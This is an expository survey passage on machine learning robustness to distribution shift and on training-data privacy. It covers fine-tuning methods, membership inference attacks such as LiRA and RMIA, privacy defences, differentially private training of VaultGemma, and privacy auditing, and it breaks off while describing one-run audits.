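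Developers now often start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training all its weights further on their own data. They can instead train only a new last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on ten shifts. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate on data from the training source (85% against 83%) but less accurate under shift (59% against 66%).

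A model with two inputs can show the cause. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs multiplying by 2. In the developer's training data, x₂ is always 0. Training only the last layer, which is the multiplier, sets it to 2, and this is correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes the feature and the multiplier together. If the multiplier starts at 0, gradual training ends with the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the multiplier 1.25, so the output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. The weight on x₁ and the multiplier changed together to fit the data, but the weight on x₂ inside the feature stayed at 1 because x₂ was 0 in every training record.

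Kumar and colleagues recommend training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the multiplier is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and leaves the feature intact. Across the ten shifts, this method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1 point on data from the training source and 10 points under shift. The advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker features, or with a new test set very similar to the old one, ordinary fine-tuning could do better under shift than training the last layer alone.

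Keeping the features intact doesn't preserve all of a model's robustness, since the new last layer can itself rely on cues specific to the training source. CLIP lost a little accuracy under shift when its developers fitted only a new classifier to ImageNet. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, instead average each weight before and after fine-tuning:

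θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about the coming shift. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, this setting raised accuracy by 3.5 points on satellite images from WILDS and by 6.2 points on its wildlife photos, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the data used for fine-tuning. The method also makes fine-tuning settings easier to choose. They found that small changes in these settings could greatly alter robustness, and that the best settings couldn't be identified from accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

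Weight averaging works here because one model was developed from the other, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one. The original model must also already be able to do the task, as CLIP can when given the class names. A network pretrained on ImageNet has no classifier for new classes, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) first trains the last layer, then fine-tunes the whole network, and averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models, but to keep their answers varied during fine-tuning rather than to withstand a shift.

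### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input. If the background predicts the label for most training images, the loss on those images soon falls close to zero, and further training on them teaches the classifier little about the birds. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given the label, p(x|y), so it has to model the whole image. To classify an image, it picks the label with the highest p(x|y)p(y), where p(y) is the label's frequency.

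In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Their system adds noise to a photo, has the model remove it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. For text, the system puts a marker for each label in turn before the passage, and chooses the label for which a language model gives the passage the highest probability.

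The table compares this method with ordinary training. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and used no information about groups or targets, even for tuning. Accuracy under shift means accuracy on data from the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst group or region for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary, no shift | Generative, no shift | Ordinary, under shift | Generative, under shift |
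|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

Model size may not explain the gain, even though the generative image model had 395 million weights and the smallest model it was compared with had 26 million. Larger versions of the ordinary network did no better on Waterbirds, and on CivilComments the generative model was smaller than the ordinary one.

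These results are impressive for a method that needs no group labels, but retraining the last layer of a pretrained network on balanced data reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. A developer who has a pretrained network and some group labels may therefore be better off retraining the last layer. Generative classifiers are also very slow, because the diffusion model has to process each image many times for every label. They don't always rely on the right features either. In a simplified mathematical setting, Li and colleagues found that a generative classifier ignored the spurious feature when the stable feature predicted the label precisely, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when the stable feature was noisy.

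### Several shifts at once

Different kinds of shift can occur together, as when a hospital acquires a new scanner in the same year that its mix of patients changes. Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of shift. In their illustration with coloured shapes, colour may predict shape in training but not in testing, some colours may be rare in training, or some may be missing from it. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training more than 100,000 models.

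Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but their effects didn't simply add together. A spurious correlation was the hardest of the three shifts, and adding another shift to it made almost no further difference. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, including some methods designed for only one.

The study also included large pretrained models that received only an image and a prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 45% on the three datasets with real shifts, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on each task averaged 68%. GPT-4o had no examples from the tasks, so the comparison is uneven, and newer models may do better. The results still support the earlier explanation of CLIP's robustness, that a large model does well on images like those it has trained on. GPT-4o was over 90% accurate on simple coloured shapes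 but only 58% accurate on tissue images, where guessing would give about 50%. Another model, LLaVA-1.5, scored between 49% and 86% on the same shapes depending on the prompt's wording.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared their new method with 24 others on seven datasets. Their image and text models were ResNet-50 and BERT, both from before 2020, so the results give little indication of how the methods rank on today's large models. IRM again did worse than ordinary training, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% against 93.3% on records of heart patients. It had also done worse in most of the WILDS tests and on the real shifts in Jeon and colleagues' study. In that study, several methods clearly beat ordinary training once the network was pretrained, which weakens the DomainBed finding that none does. On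 the datasets with real shifts, though, replacing the small pretrained network with a larger one, with no special method, helped as much as any of them. On the controlled datasets, the best augmentation schemes helped more than a larger network did.

Such trials measure a method's effect on the shifts they include, and that effect may not carry over to unforeseen shifts. Jeon and colleagues found that gains transfer, which is encouraging, but they chose all the controlled shifts from a short list of labelled attributes. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

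Gourabathina and colleagues proved a related limit for group DRO. In any population divided into groups, there is at least one group for which, if the objective omits it, either ordinary training meets the incomplete objective equally well, or some model that meets it does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. They give the example of COVID-19. New variants and vaccination changed which groups of patients mattered, so a model trained to protect the groups known early in the pandemic could have failed those that emerged later.

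## Membership inference tested on retrained classifiers

Researchers who train a model themselves know which records it trained on, so they can check every guess a membership inference attack makes. Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from training hundreds of small image classifiers and attacking each one.

### From pooled DNA to shadow models

Membership inference was studied in genetics before it was applied to machine learning. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) traces it to 2008 work by Nils Homer and colleagues on mixtures of DNA from many people. Homer and colleagues showed that the frequencies of genetic variants in a mixture can be used to identify who contributed to it. Anyone with a person's genotype can compare it with these frequencies and with those in the general population. If the genotype is consistently closer to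 the mixture over many thousands of variants, the person's DNA is probably in it.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought the attack to classifiers that return a probability for each class. The attacker can't see which records the target model trained on, so the attack practises on imitations:

1. Collect or generate records similar to the target's training data.
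2. Train several shadow models on known parts of this data, using the same algorithm or the same online service as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with records from inside and outside its training set, and label its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a second classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of output apart. Shokri and colleagues trained one for each class.
5. Query the target with the record in question and give its output to the attack model.

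The researchers trained target models on 10,000 retail transaction records using the machine-learning services Google and Amazon offered at the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy against Google's models was still 90% when the attackers had no real data and generated all the shadow models' training records by querying the target. Accuracy was over 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas.

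The simple loss attack applies one threshold to every record and needs no attack model. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that an equivalent rule that thresholds the model's confidence is nearly as accurate as the shadow-model attack. This result made the extra work of the shadow-model attack seem unnecessary, but both attacks share a weakness that average accuracy does not reveal.

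### Judging each record against its own difficulty

A membership inference attack that applies a single loss threshold to every record doesn't account for how easy each record is to classify. A clear photo of a car will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange photo may have a low loss only if the model trained on it.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, estimates how each record behaves in both situations:

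1. Train reference models on random samples of data like the target's, so that half the models train on the record and half don't.
2. Query each reference model for its confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one Gaussian (normal) distribution to the values from models that trained on the record, and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. Query the target, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the likelihood of that value under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

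The second step converts the confidences because they bunch up near 0 and 1, where a Gaussian fits badly. On the new scale, 99% becomes 4.6 and 99.9% becomes 6.9, and the values are roughly Gaussian. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test finds more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it uses a single output of the model and assumes the distributions are Gaussian.

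Suppose the target gives both the car photo and the strange photo a confidence of 95%, or 2.9 on the converted scale. For the car, reference models average 5.5 with the photo in training and 5 without it. For the strange photo, they average 4 with it and −1 without it. All four distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The loss attack gives both photos the same score. Under LiRA, however, the target's output for the car is about three times as likely if the photo was not in the training set, while its output for the strange photo is over 1,000 times as likely if the photo was in the set.

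The attacker can use the same models for every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models on random halves of a dataset, so about 128 had trained on any given record. The table compares attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of 10. The third attack, by Sablayrolles and colleagues in 2019, also adjusts for each record's difficulty but does not fit Gaussians.

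| Attack | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shadow models with an attack model | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

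Separate thresholds gave lower average accuracy than the loss attack but identified far more members at a low false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. Without an adjustment for difficulty, the other improvements they tried raised the loss attack's true-positive rate only from 0% to 0.1%. The adjustment alone raised it to 1.7%, and adding the conversion, the Gaussians and queries with mirrored and shifted copies of the photo raised it to 8.4%.

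An offline version of LiRA uses only models trained without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before knowing which record to attack. It checks whether the target model's confidence on the record is unusually high for a non-member, and it identified 7.1% of members in the same test.

The attack also works when the attacker knows less about the target. It did just as well when the reference models and the target shared no training records, although its true-positive rate fell when their data came from different sources. Using reference models with a different design from the target's lowered the rate only slightly, from 5% to 4% in one case.

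Membership inference worked best on unusual records. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 photos from another source to the CIFAR-10 training data, and these were easier to identify as training data than the ordinary photos. Photos with random wrong labels were easier still. This fits Feldman's account of memorization, since a model can only learn such a label by memorizing it.

### Attacking with few reference models

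Training 256 models is practical for small classifiers but not for large ones. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed RMIA, the robust membership inference attack, to work with very few reference models. It first divides the target model's confidence in the suspected member's correct label by the reference models' average confidence in that label. If the target's confidence is 90% and the reference average is 60%, the ratio is 1.5. RMIA then computes the same ratio for many random records from the population. Its score is the share of these records whose ratio is lower than the suspected member's, either by any amount or by at least a chosen factor. If any amount counts and 95% of the records have ratios below 1.5, the score is 0.95.

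LiRA requires an estimate of how widely a record's confidence varies across models, which a few reference models can't reliably provide. RMIA instead compares the record's likelihood ratio with those of random records to test whether it is unusual. The table gives results for offline attacks with one reference model.

| Target | LiRA: AUC | RMIA: AUC | LiRA: members found at 0.01% false positives | RMIA: members found at 0.01% false positives |
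|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.2% | 68.6% | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.0% | 87.2% | 0.54% | 2.06% |
| ImageNet | 58.7% | 72.2% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

These gains are large, but the comparison may somewhat understate LiRA's performance. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used LiRA's published code, and their results for its offline version were much worse than those Carlini and colleagues had reported.

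They also conclude that RMIA is better than LiRA with any number of reference models, but the two attacks are nearly tied in their results for 254 models. On CIFAR-100, LiRA's AUC was 91.5% and RMIA's was 91.0%, while RMIA found slightly more members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Jebreel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pollock and colleagues in which LiRA identified substantially more of the exposed records than RMIA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. RMIA is therefore the better choice for attackers who can train only a few reference models, and LiRA remains a reasonable benchmark for those who can train hundreds.

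Most of these tests draw members and non-members from the same source. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, tested other splits, such as taking all members from one health region and all non-members from the rest. Standard attacks did significantly better, even though the attackers had no information about the split. As with the White House titles, a high score can be due largely to a difference between the two groups.

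### What a positive result is worth

An attack's true-positive and false-positive rates don't determine how often its accusations are right. That share, called precision, also depends on the base rate π, the share of candidates who really are members:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tries it on 100,000 people. If half of them are members, it correctly flags 5,000 members and wrongly flags 50 non-members, so about 99% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are members, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 99, so about 50% of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate in that second case is 1% instead, it wrongly flags 990 people and precision falls to about 9%.

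Most evaluations assume that half the candidates are members, but a hospital's training set usually includes only a small part of the population an attacker might search. Even a false-positive rate that looks negligible in an evaluation can therefore mean that most people the attacker identifies as members are not. The attacker also has to achieve the intended false-positive rate without knowing the model's training set.

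### The 2026 re-evaluation

In March 2026, Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA under conditions they consider closer to practice. They gave the attacker 256 reference models and data from the same distribution as the target's, but changed three other conditions.

The original experiments had trained networks that were far more confident on training photos than on new ones. Jebreel and colleagues first reduced this overfitting in the target networks. They repeated the original training, then added stronger regularisation, including more varied image alterations and randomly switching off parts of the network. For the image datasets, they also tried starting from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the most successful version of LiRA in each case, with the threshold still set using the target's own training records.

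| Dataset | Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | As in the original tests | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised and pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | As in the original tests | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
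| CIFAR-100 | Regularised and pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | As in the original tests | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Regularised and pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Purchase records | As in the original tests | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchase records | Regularised | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

Regularisation caused little or no loss of accuracy, and pretraining weakened the attack further while making the image models more accurate. Pretraining protects only the records in the final training stage. Private records used in the earlier stage could also leak, and this experiment didn't test them.

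The second change Jebreel and colleagues made was to set the threshold to the median of the thresholds that would have worked on the reference models. Most studies choose it using the target's scores for known members and non-members, which an outsider doesn't have. That method also makes the attack look perfect at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model had about 25,000 non-members, so that rate allows a quarter of one false positive, which in practice means none, and precision is 100% whatever the base rate.

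They also lowered the base rate to 10% or 1%. The next table shows the resulting precision on CIFAR-10 at an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%, again for the most successful version of LiRA.

| Training | Half are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original tests | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularised | 97.0% | 79.2% | 26.6% |
| Regularised and pretrained | 89.2% | 48.2% | 7.9% |

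The first row nearly matches the worked example because the attack found 10.2% of members there, with an actual false-positive rate of 0.101%. The low figures on the right are therefore due more to the base rate and the weaker attack than to a badly set threshold.

Thresholds were a bigger problem when the intended false-positive rate was 0.001%. On the regularised models, the standard version of LiRA averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and the rate varied enormously between models. A version that assumes the same variance for every record was steadier. When 1% of candidates were members, an average of 80% of the records it flagged were members, but it found only 0.6% of all members. On the pretrained models, these figures were 59% and 0.08%.

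Jebreel and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness. They argue that the models most open to attack are those least suitable for release, because a hospital needs a model that works well on new patients. Their argument is plausible for these four datasets, but it depends on developers regularising well and having enough data. The accuracy gap is also an unreliable measure of the risk. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Carlini and colleagues trained, LiRA could find a hundred times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap.

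### Who is exposed changes between runs

A developer might use LiRA to find the most exposed people and remove their records. This works only if the attack identifies the same people each time the model is retrained. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with regularised models, changing only the random seeds. They counted a record as exposed if LiRA flagged it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it.

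At an intended false-positive rate of 0.001%, any two runs agreed on about half of the records that either had flagged. Across all 12 runs, 4,833 records were exposed at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) were exposed every time. At a rate of 0.1%, 18,132 records were exposed at least once and 2,748 (15.2%) every time. Changing the network or the training settings as well reduced agreement further, to 2.5% across 16 runs.

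Agreement across 12 runs is a strict test, since a single miss removes a record from the shared set. Counting a record as exposed after one detection in 128 also lets in many borderline cases. But even when Jebreel and colleagues required at least 64 correct detections and no false ones, the 12 runs had no exposed records in common.

Ranking records by how strongly their scores separated members from non-members gave more consistent results, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Two runs shared about 330 of their 500 highest-ranked records. When a record in one run's top 1% fell out of the top 1% in another, it was still in the top 3% about 70% of the time. A developer who wants to protect exposed people should therefore protect a wider group than one run identifies, or combine several runs. But each run takes a lot of computation. Training 256 small networks took about 29 hours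 on one graphics card, compared with seven minutes for a single network.

### The worst-placed person and the strongest attacker

The usual reply to these findings is that privacy tests should measure the worst case, which is why Carlini and colleagues reject average-case metrics. Security researchers also assume a capable attacker, because attacks improve after a model's release and its developer can't recall every copy.

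An attack with low precision across a population can still be precise for an unusually exposed record. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the average true-positive rate was 4%, but for one record it was 99.9%. Even if the attacker thinks there is only a 1% chance that this record is a member, a positive result raises that chance to about 91%. An attacker who already knows that the person attended the hospital would start with an estimate much higher than 1%.

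The instability between runs doesn't remove the danger either. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether a particular released model is safe. That model could expose a patient even if eleven other models would not.

The original protocol measures how much an auditor who has the training data and can train hundreds of models could detect, so it is suitable for finding leaks before release. The 2026 protocol estimates how much to believe an outsider's claim that a person's record was in the training set of a well-regularised model. Neither measures a particular person's risk, which requires separate true-positive and false-positive rates for that person's record.

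Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) made such individual estimates for medical models in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They found that aggregate measures can severely underestimate a patient's risk, and that models with more capacity leave substantially more patients highly exposed. Patients from underrepresented groups, defined by characteristics such as disease, race or insurance, were disproportionately exposed. Knolle told Physics World that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning". The researchers want developers to assess each patient's risk before releasing a model, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), where Knolle works.

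With 128 models trained without a given record, the lowest nonzero false-positive rate observable for that record is 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. A result at a rate of 0.1% therefore requires either a fitted Gaussian that is accurate far into its tail or thousands more models. Researchers often avoid this problem by pooling the scores of many records and setting one threshold for all of them. Jälkö and colleagues show that a pooled false-positive rate of 1% is an average, so the rate may be much higher for some people and close to zero for others. In their experiments, pooling also exaggerated the average true-positive rate. Rescaling each record's scores before pooling largely corrected this, even with 64 reference models.

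They find that the common practice of training every reference model on a random half of the same dataset also exaggerates the attack's success. Any two of these models share many training records, so their outputs vary less than those of models trained on fresh data. The output distributions with and without a given record then look narrower and easier to tell apart. If all the variation came from the choice of training records, a true AUC of 0.70 would appear as about 0.77. Both the original LiRA tests and the 2026 re-evaluation used such halves, so even the lower figures may be somewhat too high for independently drawn training sets.

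## Privacy defences and audits under test

To make a model leak less about its training data, a developer can change the data, the training, the model's outputs or the finished model. Only differential privacy limits every possible attack. The evidence for other defences comes from attacks that researchers have tried on them, and some of those attacks were too weak to show much.

### What each defence changes

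Several defences act during training. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Regularisation and pretraining make a model less overconfident about its training records. In CIFAR-10 tests by Jebreel and colleagues, combining the two cut the share of training records that LiRA identified by more than 90% and also raised test accuracy. RelaxLoss sets a minimum for the training loss. When the loss on a batch falls below it, RelaxLoss takes a modified step meant to raise the loss, so that training records don't reach the very low losses that reveal they were used in training.

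Teacher-ensemble defences train several teacher models on different parts of the private data, then use their answers to train a final student model. In PATE, the teachers vote on the labels of public data and the developer adds noise to the votes, which gives a differential privacy guarantee. SELENA uses neither public data nor noise. For each private record, its student learns only from teachers that didn't train on that record, so its outputs on that record should resemble its outputs on data outside the training set.

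Other defences change the training data. Deduplication removes repeated copies because models memorize repeated text more readily, but it doesn't protect a record that occurs only once. A developer can also train a teacher model on the private data, generate synthetic images, and train a student model only on those images and the teacher's outputs. Those outputs can still carry information about the teacher's training records. Some researchers have argued that the method is private because the synthetic images don't look like the real ones, but this is weak evidence of privacy.

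Output defences hide or distort the model's confidence scores. They can preserve accuracy by leaving the model's chosen answer unchanged.

Unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence after training, for example when a person withdraws consent. The most reliable method is to retrain from scratch without the record, which takes about as much computation as the original training. A faster method is to train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only the model that used the record, but each model has less data to learn from. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, for example with training steps that raise the loss on the deleted record.

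Researchers judge approximate unlearning by comparing the result with a model that was never trained on the deleted record. If the loss on that record is still unusually low, the unlearned model probably retains information about it. If the loss is unusually high, an attacker may be able to tell that someone deleted the record. Researchers often use membership inference to check, so a weak attack can make unlearning look complete when it isn't.

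### An attack that needs only the label

The HAMP defence trains a model on softened labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes. When a user submits a photo, HAMP replaces the model's scores for it with its scores for random noise images, arranged to keep the classes in their original order. The predicted class stays the same, but an attack such as LiRA can no longer measure how confident the model was.

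Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr defeated the HAMP defence in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* with an attack that uses only the predicted label. The attack submits 18 versions of a photo, some mirrored and some shifted by four pixels, and checks whether the model predicts the photo's recorded label for each. Suppose the photo shows a cat but its label is "truck". A model that memorized the photo will tend to predict "truck" for many of the altered copies, while a model that never trained on it will usually predict "cat". A simple classifier, fitted to other models' predictions, turns the 18 results into a membership score.

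When Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack, it identified 28.5% of mislabelled training photos at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. HAMP had hidden the evidence that earlier attacks used, but the model had still memorised the photos.

### Averages that hide the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues illustrate a second failure with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one person's record is in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence looks almost perfect. Adding more records makes it look even better, although that person still has no privacy.

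Real models can also expose one record far more than the average. LiRA identified one CIFAR-10 photo 99.9% of the time, although its average across all photos was only 4%. Measuring that photo's risk took 20,000 trained models, far too many for a routine test. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend canaries, records planted in the training data to imitate the most exposed ones.

The measured true-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 randomly chosen photos, it would again be about 4%. With the 500 most exposed photos, it was 63%, well below 99.9%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. With 500 mislabelled photos, the results closely matched those for the single most exposed record, and the test needed only 64 models.

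Canaries can also become less effective when they are too similar. A single photo of a boat on land is unusual, but 500 such photos would teach the model that boats can be on land, and it would no longer need to memorize each one. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because the model can't learn a general rule from them. However, they don't suit defences that first learn features from unlabelled images, because a wrong label has no effect on that stage.

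### What a fair test includes

A fair test therefore measures privacy for the most exposed records and uses an attack designed for the defence being tested. Aerni and colleagues add that it should compare the defence with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD that has similar accuracy. Researchers had usually compared their defences with far less accurate versions. In the original evaluations of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues re-examined, no DP-SGD model exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

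The five defences were HAMP, RelaxLoss, SELENA, a synthetic-data method and a method that learns features without labels. Each reached at least 88% accuracy, but the new tests found about ten times as much leakage as standard tests did. A DP-SGD model with similar accuracy leaked less than any of the five.

The DP-SGD model had no meaningful privacy guarantee, because very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 can require so little noise that the proven ε exceeds 100 million. It still gave real protection against the attacks in the test, probably because clipping limits how much any one mislabelled photo can change the model. Developers who don't need a proof of privacy may therefore do better with low-noise DP-SGD than with a purpose-built defence.

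These experiments covered one dataset, and every model was trained only on private data. They don't show how DP-SGD compares with the pretrained models in the tests by Jebreel and colleagues. Those tests measured success over all records and planted no canaries, so the most exposed people may have gained less protection.

### The cost of differential privacy

Meaningful privacy guarantees have greatly reduced accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a 2022 summary of CIFAR-10 results in which the best accuracy was 60% at an ε of about 1, compared with more than 99% without privacy. Accuracy above 80% required an ε of about 8, which barely limits an attacker. Pretraining on public data improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

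In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy throughout. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's guarantee as an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker could therefore identify at most about 7.4% of members. With 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, δ is close to one over the number of protected records, which is about the largest value that Abadi and colleagues' rule of thumb would allow.

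The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Under the group privacy rule, the guarantee for text that occurs in seven sequences has an ε of 14, which allows the probability of a training outcome to differ by a factor of more than a million depending on whether those sequences were included.

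Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. The first claim is a little too strong, because an ε of 2 still lets one sequence change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to 7.4. They agree that protecting all of each user's data together would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

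The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. ARC-E has easy science questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-E | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights (2025) | 39.1% | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights (2025) | 61.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |
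| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights (2019) | 47.9% | 51.1% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier, which is slightly generous, since GPT-2 averaged about 3 points more than VaultGemma across the six benchmarks with scores for both. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 isn't due to privacy alone, because VaultGemma used the older data and design of Gemma 2.

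To test for memorization, the developers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. A less capable model might memorize less even without differential privacy, so this test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the noise added during training.

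Scale helps because the noise in each training step doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. Sinha and McKenna found that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training with the same computing budget.

In 2026, Google's researchers turned to helping developers adapt models privately, the subject of a conference talk by McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Experiments in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) show that private fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy. Llama 3.2, a Meta model with a billion weights, sorted news articles by topic with 90.1% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.1% after private fine-tuning at an ε of 8. On a test of whether one sentence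 follows from another, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3%, compared with about 33% for guessing. VaultGemma lost less on the news task, falling from 90.7% to 83.9%.

Lowering ε from 8 to 3 led to a loss of only another 1 to 2 points in each case, so most of the loss came from switching to private training rather than from the strength of the guarantee. Better tuning might recover some of it. Private fine-tuning of Llama also leaves the original training data unprotected, as Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn, and calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

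### Turning attack errors into a bound on ε

A privacy audit uses the theoretical limit on attacks in reverse. An auditor who measures an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) can work out the smallest ε that would allow them:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a canary, such as a mislabelled photo.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it.
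3. Attack every model and count the errors.
4. Allow for chance by replacing the measured rates with confidence limits, then calculate the bound.

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without, and the attack flags 200 of the first group and 5 of the second. The measured true-positive rate is 40% and the false-positive rate is 1%, which would give an ε of 3.7. But at 95% confidence, the auditor can conclude only that the true-positive rate is at least 35.7% and the false-positive rate at most 2.3%, so the lower bound on ε is about 2.7.

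If an audit's lower bound on ε exceeds the ε that a developer claims, the software probably has a fault, and audits have exposed several. A bound below the claimed ε doesn't confirm the claim, because a stronger attack might raise the bound. Developers can also audit their own software. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library, used in training VaultGemma, that includes auditing tools.

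Many auditors get a higher bound from the same errors by assuming the algorithm follows the Gaussian curve that μ describes. In the example, μ is at least 1.6, which corresponds to an ε of 7.8 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The assumption is approximately right for DP-SGD, but Modi and colleagues classify it as a heuristic because it can inflate the result. Without the assumption, even a perfect attack on 200 models of each kind would give a lower bound on ε of only about 4.

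### Auditing with one training run

In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced a one-run audit for models too large to retrain. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest attack scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

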